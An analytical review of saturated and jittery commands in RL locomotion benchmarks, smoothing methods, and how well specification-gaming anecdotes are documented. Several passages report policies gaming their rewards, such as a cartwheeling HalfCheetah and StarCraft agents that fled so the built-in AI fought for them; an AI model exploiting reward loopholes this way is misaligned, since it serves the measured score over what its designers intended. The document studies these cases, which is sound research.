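The theorem doesn't determine the command when k is exactly zero in the first case, or exactly 1 or −1 in the second. If that condition lasts, a bang-bang controller may have to switch infinitely often to keep the body in the desired state. Engineers call this chattering. A simulated policy can't switch infinitely often because it issues a limited number of commands per second. But it could switch at every step, so trying to hold a steady state with only extreme commands is one way saturation can lead to jitter.

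The derivation also assumes continuous time and predictable physics, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly to a policy that acts in discrete steps, especially one limited to two commands. Seyde and colleagues treat the theorem as an approximation and judge the time steps in their tasks short enough for it to be useful.

### How little the Gym control costs discourage

The Gym tasks use a quadratic cost, which seems to favour moderate commands, but the weight on that cost matters as much as its shape. The calculation below applies the theory to HalfCheetah as an illustration and doesn't come from Seyde and colleagues.

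With HalfCheetah's control weight of 0.1, each motor's best command maximises

ka − 0.1a²

In HalfCheetah, a motor command a, limited to the range −1 to 1, incurs a penalty of 0.1a². Suppose the command also adds ka to the forward reward earned by the end of the episode. The net gain, ka − 0.1a², has slope k − 0.2a, so it is highest at a = 5k, or at the nearest limit if 5k is out of range. The best command is therefore at a limit whenever |k| is at least 0.2. HalfCheetah earns 20 points per metre, so a full command is best if it adds at least a centimetre to the distance covered by the end of the episode.

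The same calculation for the other bodies, with the current default weights, gives very different thresholds:

| Body | Best command before clipping | Size of k at which it saturates | Extra distance from a full command at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker2d | 500k | 0.002 | 0.016 mm |
| Humanoid | 5k | 0.08 | 0.4 mm |
| HalfCheetah | 5k | 0.2 | 10 mm |
| Ant | k | 1 | 50 mm |

These figures count only distance. A command that helps prevent a fall also protects the survival bonus, which makes k larger. The reward therefore gives almost no incentive to use smaller commands in Hopper and Walker2d, but gives some in Ant. The table doesn't show how often each body's commands saturate, because that depends on the values k takes during a real gait, and nobody appears to have measured them.

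A reader's comment under *jitters no evidence of stupidity in rl*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler version of the argument. Over a short time, a double-strength command has about the same effect as a normal one held for twice as long. A quadratic penalty is higher for the short, strong command, but the difference is tiny on HalfCheetah. The penalty is 0.1 points for one motor at full command for one step and 0.05 points at half command for two steps. The difference equals the reward for 2.5 millimetres of travel.

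Reda and colleagues describe PPO experiments in which torque limits ranged from 0.6 to 1.6 times their normal values. Policies with higher limits earned more reward, as one would expect if the normal limits often held the policies back. Stronger motors may also have made learning easier, though, so the result doesn't prove that the finished policies were saturated.

### Policies with only two commands per motor

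Seyde and colleagues tested the idea on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, not on the Gym tasks. These included making a cheetah and a quadruped run, making a walker, a dog and a humanoid walk, and swinging up a pole on a cart. They classify six of the eight tasks as having no action cost and the other two, Humanoid Walk and one of the two pole tasks, as having a quadratic cost. Most of their evidence therefore comes from tasks where the theory predicts bang-bang control most clearly.

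An ordinary policy outputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for each motor and draws a command from it. Seyde and colleagues replaced this with a Bernoulli distribution, a weighted coin toss between the lowest and highest command. A cheetah with six motors has only 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of these commands at each step. The researchers trained both kinds of policy with PPO, SAC, MPO (another off-policy actor-critic method) and DreamerV2, which learns a model of the task from camera images. Each experiment used four seeds.

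The two-valued policies generally did about as well as the Gaussian ones, with exceptions mostly on simple tasks. With SAC, they did worse on the pole tasks, and with DreamerV2, they did poorly on a task where a finger spins an object. On the pole task with an action penalty, they swung the pole up and balanced it but kept incurring the penalty for full commands when tiny ones would have been enough.

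The Gaussian policies might have earned similar returns without using extreme commands, so Seyde and colleagues sorted the commands of trained MPO policies into 11 bins over an episode of 1,000 steps. The Gaussian policies mostly chose commands near the limits, especially on the finger, walker and quadruped tasks. On the pole task with an action cost, the policy used extreme commands for the swing and commands near zero for balancing. On Humanoid Walk, the pattern differed across motors and seeds.

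These histograms are good evidence of saturation, but they can't measure jitter because they discard the order of the commands. A motor that reverses once every 50 steps and one that reverses at every step can have the same histogram.

The two-valued policies might also have succeeded because full commands move the body a long way, which helps a policy explore and could make up for a cruder final gait. To separate exploration from the final gait, the team trained new policies to imitate a finished Gaussian policy. The imitator controlled the body while the finished policy supplied the correct commands. For the two-valued imitator, the team rounded those commands to the nearest extreme.

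The two-valued imitators did almost as well as Gaussian imitators on every task except the humanoid's, where intermediate commands evidently mattered. The humanoid's reward includes an action cost, and its balance may also need finer control, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

### Robustness and penalties in the same experiments

Seyde and colleagues trained MPO policies on a cart and pole, a walker and a quadruped with altered masses, shapes, friction or damping. Policies limited to the two extreme commands performed about as well as policies that could also choose values in between. The team also tested finished policies with slower control, noisy or delayed sensors, and readings that froze or dropped to zero, and again found no clear disadvantage for the two-valued policies. They suggest that the body's inertia smooths the sudden changes in torque. All these tests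 were in simulation and measured task performance, so they don't show what the commands would do to a real motor or gearbox.

The team then added penalties to the reward to discourage extreme commands. One was a quadratic penalty on the size of the commands. Another penalised the difference between consecutive commands, which required adding the previous command to the policy's inputs. Both worked on the quadruped, making its commands smaller and smoother. But the new gaits were only slightly more robust, and the quadruped earned less of the original reward.

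Penalties can also prevent learning altogether. In one set of tests, the walker and the quadruped received reward only when they were already performing fairly well, but incurred a penalty for large commands throughout. Gaussian policies learned to avoid the penalty instead of exploring to find the reward, and ended with returns of about zero. Two-valued policies solved the tasks because their penalty was the same whatever they did, so they could not reduce it by exploring less.

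### Three ways to measure jitter

The control cost in the Gym rewards is a poor measure of jitter because it doesn't depend on the order of the commands. A motor command that alternates between −1 and 1 incurs the same penalty as one that stays at 1.

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a measure based on frequency. It splits the sequence of commands into regular oscillations of different speeds and computes

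Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) Σ M_i f_i

Here f_i is the frequency of oscillation i, M_i is its strength, n is the number of frequencies and f_s is the number of commands per second. Stronger and faster oscillations raise the score. HalfCheetah receives 20 commands per second, so its commands can oscillate at most 10 times per second. An oscillation at that frequency scores ten times as much as an equally strong one at one cycle per second.

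The score also falls if the commands simply become weaker, so a policy that does nothing scores zero. Its scale isn't standard. Mysore and colleagues report a score of about 0.0065 for SAC on Ant, while a 2026 benchmark that uses the same measure reports about 1.9. The tasks are different versions of Ant, but the roughly 300-fold gap more likely comes from how each team scaled the calculation. Scores are therefore comparable only within one study and one task.

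Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler measure called the continuity cost:

C = 100 × average of [(a_{t+1} − a_t) / Δ_max]²

Δ_max is the largest possible change in a command. The cost is 0 for a constant command and 100 for one that jumps from limit to limit at every step. A command that switches between its limits every ten steps scores 10. One that alternates between −0.1 and 0.1 at every step scores 1, although it changes ten times as often. A high continuity cost can therefore reflect occasional large jumps rather than frequent small ones. Also reporting the share of commands at the limits would help to distinguish the two.

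A third option is to measure what share of the variation is fast, whatever its overall strength. *Athena-WBC* (2026), a paper on humanoid control, measures the share between 8 and 25 cycles per second. This share was 0.063 for a controller trained without smoothing and 0.009 for the baseline. The controller trained without smoothing also followed the target movements more successfully, which *Athena-WBC* takes as evidence that smoothing penalties in the reward can limit performance.

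### Where jitter comes from

Part of the jitter during training comes from exploration. SAC adds fresh random noise to its commands at every step. Raffin and colleagues trained it on PyBullet's HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2D, with ten runs for each setting. Removing the noise roughly halved the continuity cost during training, from a range of 3.6 to 5.1 to a range of 1.8 to 2.6.

When the exploration noise depended on the body's state and the noise function changed only every eight steps, Hopper's average return rose from 2,434 to 2,646 and its continuity cost fell from 3.6 to 2.4. Hopper therefore did not need rapid random changes to learn well.

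A trained policy can still jitter when exploration noise is turned off. In *ODE-based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to high-frequency noise in the policy's inputs and to neural networks that react too sharply to small input changes. The second cause is more relevant to the standard MuJoCo tasks, which don't add sensor noise.

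Mysore and colleagues found jitter even in a toy problem with no noise or complicated physics. The policy's input was the gap between its position and a target, and the correct command equalled that gap. The trained policies instead gave strong commands in one direction or the other, so they kept oscillating around the target. The team suspects that oscillation learned early in training acts as a local optimum. The best command was known to be smooth, so the jitter was a failure of learning rather than an exploit of the reward.

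### Smoothing the commands

*Improving Temporal Smoothness of Deterministic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Continuous Actions* (De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen, 2021) lists three simple remedies for jitter: letting the policy choose the change in each command instead of the command itself, filtering out fast oscillations, and penalising roughness in the reward.

Penalties and filters both have drawbacks. *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (Christmann, Luo and colleagues, 2024) notes that a small penalty may have no effect on a policy, while a large one may make it hardly move. A filter can make the policy's unfiltered commands oscillate even more. The filter's output also depends on past commands, so a policy without access to that history can't fully predict the effect of its next command.

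Raising the existing control cost is another option. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) increased Hopper's control weight from 0.001 to 0.5 to encourage smoother control. Full commands on all three motors then reduce the reward by 1.5 points per step, more than the survival bonus adds. By the earlier calculation, a full command would have to add at least 8 millimetres of travel to be the best choice, compared with 0.016 millimetres under the normal weight.

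Mysore and colleagues took a different approach, called CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness). It leaves the reward alone and changes what the policy network tries to maximise:

J_CAPS = J − λ_T ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

J is the usual training objective, π(s) is the command in state s, and s̄_t is a slightly altered copy of the current state. The first penalty discourages changes between consecutive commands, and the second discourages different commands in similar states. The weights λ_T and λ_S set their strength.

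On version 2 of Ant, with 11 trained policies per condition, CAPS reduced the jitter score for all four algorithms tested. With PPO, the score fell by 74% while the average return rose from 3,735 to 4,257. Average returns also rose with SAC, TD3 and DDPG. Results varied too much between policies for any single increase to be conclusive, but there was no sign that Ant needed jitter to earn reward. A low jitter score does not guarantee good performance. Before smoothing, DDPG had the lowest jitter score of the four algorithms, but its return was only 225, less than a quarter of what an Ant earns by standing still for a whole episode.

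Christmann and colleagues' benchmark compared seven smoothing methods with ordinary PPO over nine seeds. Two methods that combined a less sensitive network with a smoothing penalty raised Ant's return from 833 to about 1,680 and more than halved its jitter score. But training lasted only 400,000 steps, and the ordinary PPO policies scored less than an Ant that stands still. The results are therefore weak evidence about jitter in a fast, fully trained Ant.

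Christmann and colleagues recommend a combination of methods that improved smoothness by 26.8% on average and reduced performance by at most 2.8%. Those figures exclude Ant and a lunar-landing task because results on those two tasks varied too much between methods.

More recent methods refine the penalty. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, penalise second-order differences, a_{t+1} − 2a_t + a_{t−1}. This penalises a command that rises and then falls, but not one that rises steadily, so the policy can still make large, gradual changes.

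Ko, Goo and Hong (2026), in *DAMPER*, address conflicts between smoothness and reward. At each update, their method calculates one change to the weights that should raise the return (g_R) and another that should make consecutive commands more alike (g_T). If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the second:

g̃_T = g_T − [(g_R·g_T) / ‖g_R‖²] g_R

It then scales what remains and adds it to g_R. The tests ran TD3 and SAC on Gymnasium's Hopper, Walker and Ant, using five seeds. The table compares the method with no smoothing and with Grad-CAPS, a later variant of CAPS. Each cell gives the average return followed by the jitter score.

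| Algorithm and body | No smoothing | Grad-CAPS | DAMPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, Hopper | 3,604 / 3.06 | 3,371 / 1.29 | 3,078 / 0.24 |
| TD3, Walker | 4,596 / 1.94 | 5,046 / 1.41 | 4,275 / 0.35 |
| TD3, Ant | 4,749 / 2.04 | 4,201 / 1.71 | 5,281 / 1.26 |
| SAC, Hopper | 3,059 / 0.71 | 3,144 / 0.49 | 3,384 / 0.57 |
| SAC, Walker | 4,771 / 0.75 | 5,060 / 0.59 | 4,402 / 0.27 |
| SAC, Ant | 5,001 / 1.94 | 5,675 / 1.80 | 4,564 / 1.21 |

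Without smoothing, TD3's jitter score on Hopper was over four times SAC's, although the body and reward were the same. TD3 also earned a somewhat higher return on Hopper. On Walker, its jitter score was more than twice SAC's and its return was slightly lower. The amount of jitter therefore depends heavily on the learning algorithm, not only on the reward.

Walker's returns also rose under mild smoothing and fell under the strongest. This suggests that some of its jitter was wasteful but that it needed some rapid command changes, perhaps for balance. This reading is tentative because the results come from five seeds and varied widely between them.

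Ko and colleagues also trained a Hopper with the conflicting part of the smoothing update left in. It had the lowest jitter score of any Hopper they report, 0.053, but an average return of only 317. A Hopper that stands still for a whole episode earns about 1,000, so this one must usually have fallen well before the end.

### What happens on real machines

Real motors can't change their torque instantly, and rapid reversals heat them and wear out the parts they drive. Raffin and colleagues tried SAC's usual exploration noise on a robot neck moved by four tendons, but had to stop early because the rapidly changing commands were damaging the tendons. With smoother noise, they trained the neck successfully on the real machine.

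Mysore and colleagues saw similar problems with a small drone. Controllers from an earlier method tracked the pilot's instructions well in simulation, but their oscillating commands could overheat the real motors or make the drone impossible to fly. Controllers trained with CAPS used almost 80% less power.

*An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest walking example. The researchers trained a cat-sized, four-legged robot with eight joints in PyBullet, rewarding it only for forward distance. SAC learned to send high-frequency commands. They compared it with a controller that moves each joint in a smooth, repeating wave without using sensors.

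| Controller | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Smooth waves | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

SAC lost 95% of its speed on the real robot, while the smooth controller lost about a third. The simulation included the robot's springy joints but left out its motor dynamics, so SAC had trained with motors that responded better than the real ones. Jitter probably caused much of the loss, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because the two controllers also differ in their use of sensors and in the gaits they can produce.

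Christmann and colleagues also found that when someone lifted a real quadruped or flipped it over, ordinary policies sometimes responded with sudden bursts of high-frequency commands. Under a policy trained with one of the smoothing methods, the robot stopped moving until it was back on its feet. Varying the simulated friction, masses and sensor noise during training made the real robot's control smoother, even without a smoothing method.

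### Whether extreme commands are an exploit

In the Gym tasks, saturation doesn't really count as a reward exploit, because the rewards include a penalty for large commands and the policy incurs it. On HalfCheetah, where the stated goal is to run as fast as possible, full commands are often the correct solution. If the designers wanted gentler control, they needed a larger penalty.

Jitter is different because the Gym rewards have no term for it. *jitters no evidence of stupidity in rl* argues that people misjudge it because animals have to save energy and avoid injury, while a trained agent usually has no such needs. The post goes too far when it extends its claim that agents can't tell rest from action to continuous control, where the control cost slightly penalises any nonzero command. But it is right that nothing in the reward favours a steady command over an alternating one of the same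 size.

A reply to the post argues the opposite: if an agent keeps switching actions when its situation has hardly changed, its estimates of which action is best may be unreliable. The toy problem and the improved returns under mild smoothing support this view. In those cases, jitter is a training failure that reduces reward only slightly, not an exploit or the best response to the reward.

Some features of a gait may also have no effect on the return. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) gradually altered the commands of a policy trained on version 3 of Ant, using a method for changing a network's weights without reducing its performance. The legs moved in a different pattern, but the return and average speed stayed about the same. Random changes of the same size cut the return by more than half, so the return did depend on the commands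 in general. A policy might similarly be able to lose some of its jitter without losing reward, but the experiment didn't measure jitter.

Reda and colleagues' tests in PyBullet suggest that the best control frequency differs between bodies. They trained TD3 policies to hold each command for one or more steps; holding it for more than one rules out the fastest jitter. Ant learned best when it held each command for two steps, and Humanoid for three or four. The choice made little difference to HalfCheetah. Hopper and Walker2D did best with a new command at every step, but this could be because they need quick corrections to stay upright, not because jitter helps them.

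The case for calling jitter an exploit is strongest when a policy depends on it to move. The sliding Ant did, and the four-legged robot's SAC policy may have too. Even there, the simulator was partly responsible, because it let feet slide too easily or motors respond too well. One could test a jittery Hopper or Walker2d by retraining it with a realistic motor delay under the same reward. If the new policies were smoother and earned as much reward, the original jitter was unnecessary. If they earned much less, one would still have to check whether they had lost the benefit of jitter or just the ability to react quickly.

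## How far the reports can be trusted

Researchers can measure saturation and jitter from logged commands across any number of runs. Most reports of odd gaits provide less evidence, usually a written description or a short video. The evidence needed depends on whether a report claims that a policy behaved this way at least once, that policies often do, or that a particular cause was responsible.

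A good report answers six questions:

1. Who trained the policy, and is the account theirs?
2. Which algorithm, body and version of the task did they use?
3. How many seeds did they run, and how many of those produced the behaviour?
4. What return did the behaviour earn, and what did the intended gait earn?
5. Does a video, the code or the trained policy survive?
6. Did anyone change the suspected cause and train again, or is the explanation a guess?

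A first-hand account with a video is enough to show that a behaviour occurred. Showing how often it occurs requires counting the random seeds that produce it, and explaining why it occurs requires returns and experiments.

### The cases side by side

The table applies these questions to the main cases. "Not given" means the source does not report the return for this particular behaviour, though it may report an average over all its runs.

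| Behaviour and source | Algorithm and task | Runs | Return of the odd behaviour | Known record | Was the cause tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah on its back (Irpan) | NAF, version not stated | one clip | not given | video | no, a "best guess" |
| HalfCheetah on its back (Plappert and colleagues) | DDPG, version not stated | not stated | lower than after escaping it | written account | partly, by changing exploration |
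| HalfCheetah cartwheeling (Zhang and colleagues) | PETS, version 3 | searches of 40 runs, then 5 seeds; cartwheels not counted | about 50,000, against 10,000 for running | video | reward compared, physics not tested |
| HalfCheetah floating (Chiappa and colleagues) | SAC, PyBullet | 5 seeds per experiment; floating not counted | not given | written account | partly, by limiting changes to the limbs |
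| Ant sliding on jittering feet (Lupu and colleagues) | probably SAC, their own Ant in MuJoCo | not stated | "high", no figure | written account | yes, by changing the contact settings |
| Ant standing still (*Neural Approaches to Co-Optimization in Robotics*) | body and policy trained together, on a slope | 7 of 8 seeds | lower than with modified training | written account | yes, by changing the training |
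| Walker2D standing or falling forward (Reda and colleagues) | TD3, PyBullet | 10 per bonus value | lower than with the default bonus | written account | yes, by varying the bonus |
| Walker2d dragging a leg (*Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization*) | PPO, a copy of the task in DART | not stated | not given | written account | no |
| Humanoid hopping, swirling or walking backwards (Mania and colleagues) | ARS, version 1 | 100 seeds; odd gaits not counted | not given | written account | no |
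| Humanoid walking sideways or backwards (Salimans and colleagues) | ES, version not stated | not counted | 70% to 100% of the best, in the first version only | videos of several policies | no |
| Humanoid flailing its arms (viewers of DeepMind's video) | PPO, DeepMind's own humanoid | selected clips | not given | video | no |
| Humanoid moving on its hips (Batra and colleagues, in *AI Finds A Way*) | PPGA, no termination rule | not stated | not given | quoted statement | no |
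| Humanoid flying (tingxfan) | PPO with a curiosity reward, PyBullet | one clip | not given | video | no |
| Commands at their limits (Seyde and colleagues) | four algorithms, Control Suite | 4 seeds | given | command histograms | yes, with two-valued policies |
| Jitter in Ant (Mysore and colleagues) | four algorithms, version 2 | 11 policies per condition | given | jitter scores | yes, by smoothing |

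All of these accounts are first-hand except the one about the humanoid's arms, which the people who trained it never mentioned. Only the account of the Ant on a slope gives the number of seeds that ended in the odd behaviour, and that behaviour was standing still, which people are unlikely to share for entertainment.

The cartwheeling HalfCheetah is the best-documented strange gait. The main gaps are the number of runs that cartwheeled and a test of the physics.

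The two reports of an inverted HalfCheetah each offer little evidence, but they come from different teams using different algorithms, so a bug in Irpan's NAF code couldn't explain the DDPG result.

### How the stories change as people retell them

In June 2018, four months after publishing the post with the HalfCheetah video, Irpan added a note asking anyone who cites one of its examples to cite the paper that the example came from. This is easy for most of the examples, such as a robot arm that flipped a Lego brick instead of stacking it. It doesn't work for the inverted HalfCheetah, because the post is the original source and names the algorithm but no paper that describes the gait.

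The same post contains three stories that Irpan heard secondhand. A coworker's agent, learning to navigate a room, immediately ended the episode by leaving the permitted area, because a longer episode risked more negative reward. A friend's simulated arm had to reach a point above a table, but hit the table so hard that the target moved to the arm. A simulated hand described in a researcher's talk punched a nail in without using the hammer, and after a change to the reward it threw the hammer at the nail. Irpan says he has seen no video of any of these, but that none of them sounds implausible.

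Plausibility is weak support, since an invented or garbled story would also seem plausible if it matched what experienced people expect. The caveat covers only those three stories, not the HalfCheetah clip, which appears later in the post with its video. Someone citing the post carelessly could therefore treat the HalfCheetah behaviour as hearsay or the thrown hammer as documented.

The post also restates an assumption as fact. Irpan notes that DeepMind trained its obstacle-course humanoid with 64 workers for over 100 hours and, because the paper doesn't define a worker, writes "I assume it means 1 CPU". Two paragraphs later, the post refers to "the fact that this needed 6400 CPU hours". A reader of the post can still catch the assumption, but a later author who copied only the total would leave it out.

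Bellegarda and Byl were more careful when they suggested a cause for the same humanoid's flailing arms. They called the flailing "(probably)" non-optimal and a "probable" local optimum. Anyone who cited them without those two words would be presenting a guess as a finding.

Writers on AI safety often take these stories from Victoria Krakovna's public spreadsheet of specification gaming examples, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe in the DeepMind post *Specification gaming*. A third party's copy of the spreadsheet, titled *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. It lists Irpan's post as the place where two of them were found: the Lego brick and an evolved circuit that depended on a disconnected logic gate. It doesn't include the inverted HalfCheetah or any of the three secondhand stories.

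The HalfCheetah's absence fits the list's own rule. The introduction, as reproduced in another repost titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, limits the list to "behaviors that are clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", and Irpan had presented the inverted gait as a suboptimal solution. The other two large collections also omit it. Its use in lectures and papers is harder to trace, because people can show a clip without citing anything. The detail most likely to be lost there is that Irpan called his five-step account of how the gait developed a "best guess".

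The cartwheeling HalfCheetah did enter Krakovna's list, but its description later changed. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the algorithm exploited the reward for forward speed, "resulting in overflow error and visual hilarity". This matches Zhang and colleagues' account, in which the cartwheel earned the reward and the overflow only stopped the run. In *Goal Misgeneralisation*, the algorithm "exploits an overflow error" to reach high speed by spinning. This version makes the overflow the cause of the speed, and so presents a reward exploit as a simulator fault. The change could have come from a later version of the list or from whoever reposted it.

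The repost's title is wrong too. Goal misgeneralisation usually refers to a system that learns the wrong goal even though its training reward was right, and the spreadsheet links to a separate list of examples for it. Some attributions also changed, though not always for the worse. The entry on an aircraft-landing program, which Feldt evolved in the 1990s, now credits the 2018 collection that retold the story and no longer credits Feldt. But the entry on a soccer robot that vibrated against the ball, previously credited to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, now recovers an earlier source by noting that the paper was citing Andrew and Teller.

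### How the three collections gathered and checked their stories

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* began with a call for anecdotes, sent to mailing lists on digital evolution. The organisers received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. *AI Finds A Way* began with a similar call, which its organisers sent through their networks and posted on social media. They also approached researchers directly, including some who had told them a story "over drinks at a conference". Krakovna's list merged several existing lists, and anyone can propose an addition through an online form.

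The first collection lists its contributors, who ran the experiments, as co-authors. Its abstract calls the collection "fact-checked", but the description of how the organisers compiled it doesn't specify what they checked.

*AI Finds A Way* is clearer about its procedure. The organisers credit contributors by name instead of offering co-authorship, which had caused difficulties the first time. They asked anyone who submitted a story about someone else's experiment to suggest a contact for a first-hand account. The researchers' own words appear as separate quotations, and a supplement lists the source of every story. The organisers also promised contributors a chance to read the paper before its final release.

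These steps protect against distortion in retelling, but they can't correct a researcher's own mistaken explanation, because the call didn't ask for code, logs, seeds or returns. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* argues that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. That seems right, but it doesn't make them equally reliable about what caused the behaviour.

Krakovna decides whether each submission fits the definition of specification gaming, but that doesn't establish that the event happened as described. Readers can check some of this themselves, because the spreadsheet links to original sources and, for many entries, to a video. The sources vary a lot in reliability, which is hard to see when every entry is laid out in the same format. Some are journal articles, but the report of a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards comes from a tweet,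 and the report of a program that inferred image labels from where the files were stored comes from a comment on the forum Hacker News.

*AI Finds A Way* describes 16 of its 26 stories as newly documented and told first-hand, and the other 10 as drawn from the public record. The figure of 16 is generous, because the supplement counts a story as new if a researcher supplied any new detail. The AlphaGo entry, for example, combines a published interview with one new recollection. An entry on an image-conversion program that hid photographs inside maps also counts as new, although it retells a 2017 paper and the story was already on Krakovna's list. The Humanoid story does qualify as new and first-hand, because the researchers wrote their description of the hip gait for the collection.

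For the standard locomotion bodies, all three collections have surprisingly little:

| Collection | Stories | Standard bodies |
|---|---|---|
| *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* | 32 | none; its walkers include evolved block creatures and a six-legged robot |
| *Specification Gaming Examples* | 62 | HalfCheetah cartwheeling |
| *AI Finds A Way* | 26 | Humanoid moving on its hips |

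*Goal Misgeneralisation* adds one more, a Walker that learned to move on one leg, and credits it to *PEBBLE*, a 2021 paper on learning from human feedback. Most of the cases in the grading table are still missing from the collections. They come from remarks in technical papers, often a sentence or two in an appendix or caption.

The collections also overlap. Fourteen of the 62 spreadsheet entries come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, and at least six of the 26 stories in *AI Finds A Way* were already in the spreadsheet. Krakovna and two of the earlier paper's lead authors co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*. A story that appears in all three collections is still only one piece of evidence.

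### Which gaits reach the record

People share failures that are fun to watch. The spreadsheet's description of the cartwheel includes "visual hilarity", and Irpan introduces the inverted HalfCheetah as one of "my favorite videos". OpenAI's well-known clip of a boat that circled to collect points instead of finishing its race at first annoyed Irpan, who thought the lesson obvious. But when writing the post, Irpan couldn't find a more compelling video of a badly specified reward. For a walking example, Krakovna and colleagues chose a YouTube video by Code Bullet, in which a simulated robot hooks its legs together and slides along the ground. The video is an excellent illustration but doesn't use a standard benchmark.

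Attention to these stories brings in more of them. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a thread on the Alignment Forum, a commenter reports that recent publicity for the list had led to a number of new submissions. *AI Finds A Way* included a sample anecdote with its call for submissions, as a guide to length, detail and "surprise factor". Selecting for surprise is sensible in a collection of surprises, but it means the stories aren't a representative sample of what training usually produces.

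Selective sharing can greatly distort the record of how often funny gaits occur. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1% of runs end in a funny gait and 20% end with the body falling on its face. If researchers share half of the funny gaits and one in a thousand of the falls, the record will contain 25 funny gaits for every fall, although falls are 20 times as common in the actual runs.

Readers can spot unremarkable failures when a paper includes pictures of its policies. Sun and colleagues published frames of their trained policies alongside the returns, and the frames show that most of their ordinary PPO Hoppers had learned to jump as far as possible and then fall down. Duan and colleagues had warned about this lunge in 2016. Readers who saw only a graph of the returns would have taken it for a slightly weak algorithm.

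Most papers print only the graph and don't describe the gait. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a task is meant to test whether an algorithm can maximise a given reward, it doesn't matter whether the policy uses a loophole, and finding one is even a good sign. A paper with that purpose has no particular reason to describe the gait. Irpan adds that negative results are the ones researchers meet most often, but they are hard to write a story around. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* notes that researchers tend to fix the bug, change the experiment and move on.

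Returns also influence which policies researchers watch. In an experiment described in that collection, Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, scoring each by how high its lowest block rose. Some scores suddenly improved almost tenfold. Krcah discovered only by watching the creatures that they were tall poles that somersaulted without jumping. Zhang and colleagues' HalfCheetahs were just as conspicuous because they scored five times the normal return and crashed the simulator. Researchers have no such reason to watch a Walker2d that drags one leg but earns an ordinary return.

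Even a rising return can hide the problem. In *AI Finds A Way*, Jakob Foerster recalls training teams of agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II. The rewards went up, and the researchers thought training was going well. When they watched, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the learned policies controlled them, so the game's own, fairly competent AI took over and fought for them.

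People tend to share spectacular gaits, which makes them seem more common than they are compared with other failures. Papers often report only returns, which hides odd gaits that nobody watched. The overall rate of unnatural gaits and exploits could therefore be higher or lower than the stories suggest.

### What a single run can establish

A good reply to much of this criticism is that some claims need only one run. If someone says that a reward function rules out travelling upside down, a single policy that earns reward upside down refutes the claim, even if the researcher picked the funniest clip out of a thousand. Batra and colleagues assumed that a Humanoid couldn't move with its feet off the ground almost all the time, and one gait disproved this.

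The reply holds even if the learning algorithm was faulty. If a bug in Irpan's code caused the policy to end up on its back, the clip would be poor evidence about NAF. But it would still show that HalfCheetah's body can travel that way, and the distance would still earn reward under the published formula.

The run has to be well documented. Ideally, researchers would publish the trained policy, code, task version and seed so that others could replay the episode and measure whatever the report left out. Pardo and colleagues came close by publishing the code and videos for their Hopper, which lunges just before time runs out. A video with a named task is weaker evidence but is usually enough to show that the motion occurred. For the hip-gliding Humanoid, readers have only the researchers' account. There is no reason to doubt it, but nobody can use it to check the simulator's friction.

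Many retellings do more than report that a gait occurred; they call it an exploit or a simulator fault. A single run can't show either, because both claims need a comparison. *AI Finds A Way* goes further and says that its stories demonstrate that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". The collection supports this well in the sense that many research groups have met such behaviour, because its stories represent the work of over 100 researchers in several fields. It can't show that a large share of training runs go this way, because it doesn't count the runs that went as expected.

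Rare gaits can still matter. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of independent runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an exploit gait appears in 1% of trained policies, someone who trains five policies has about a 5% chance of seeing it, and someone who trains 300 has about a 95% chance. A researcher comparing two algorithms over five seeds could reasonably ignore a gait that rare, but it matters to a team that trains hundreds of policies and keeps only the one with the highest return. If the gait appears and its return is five times that of running, the team will keep the policy that uses it.
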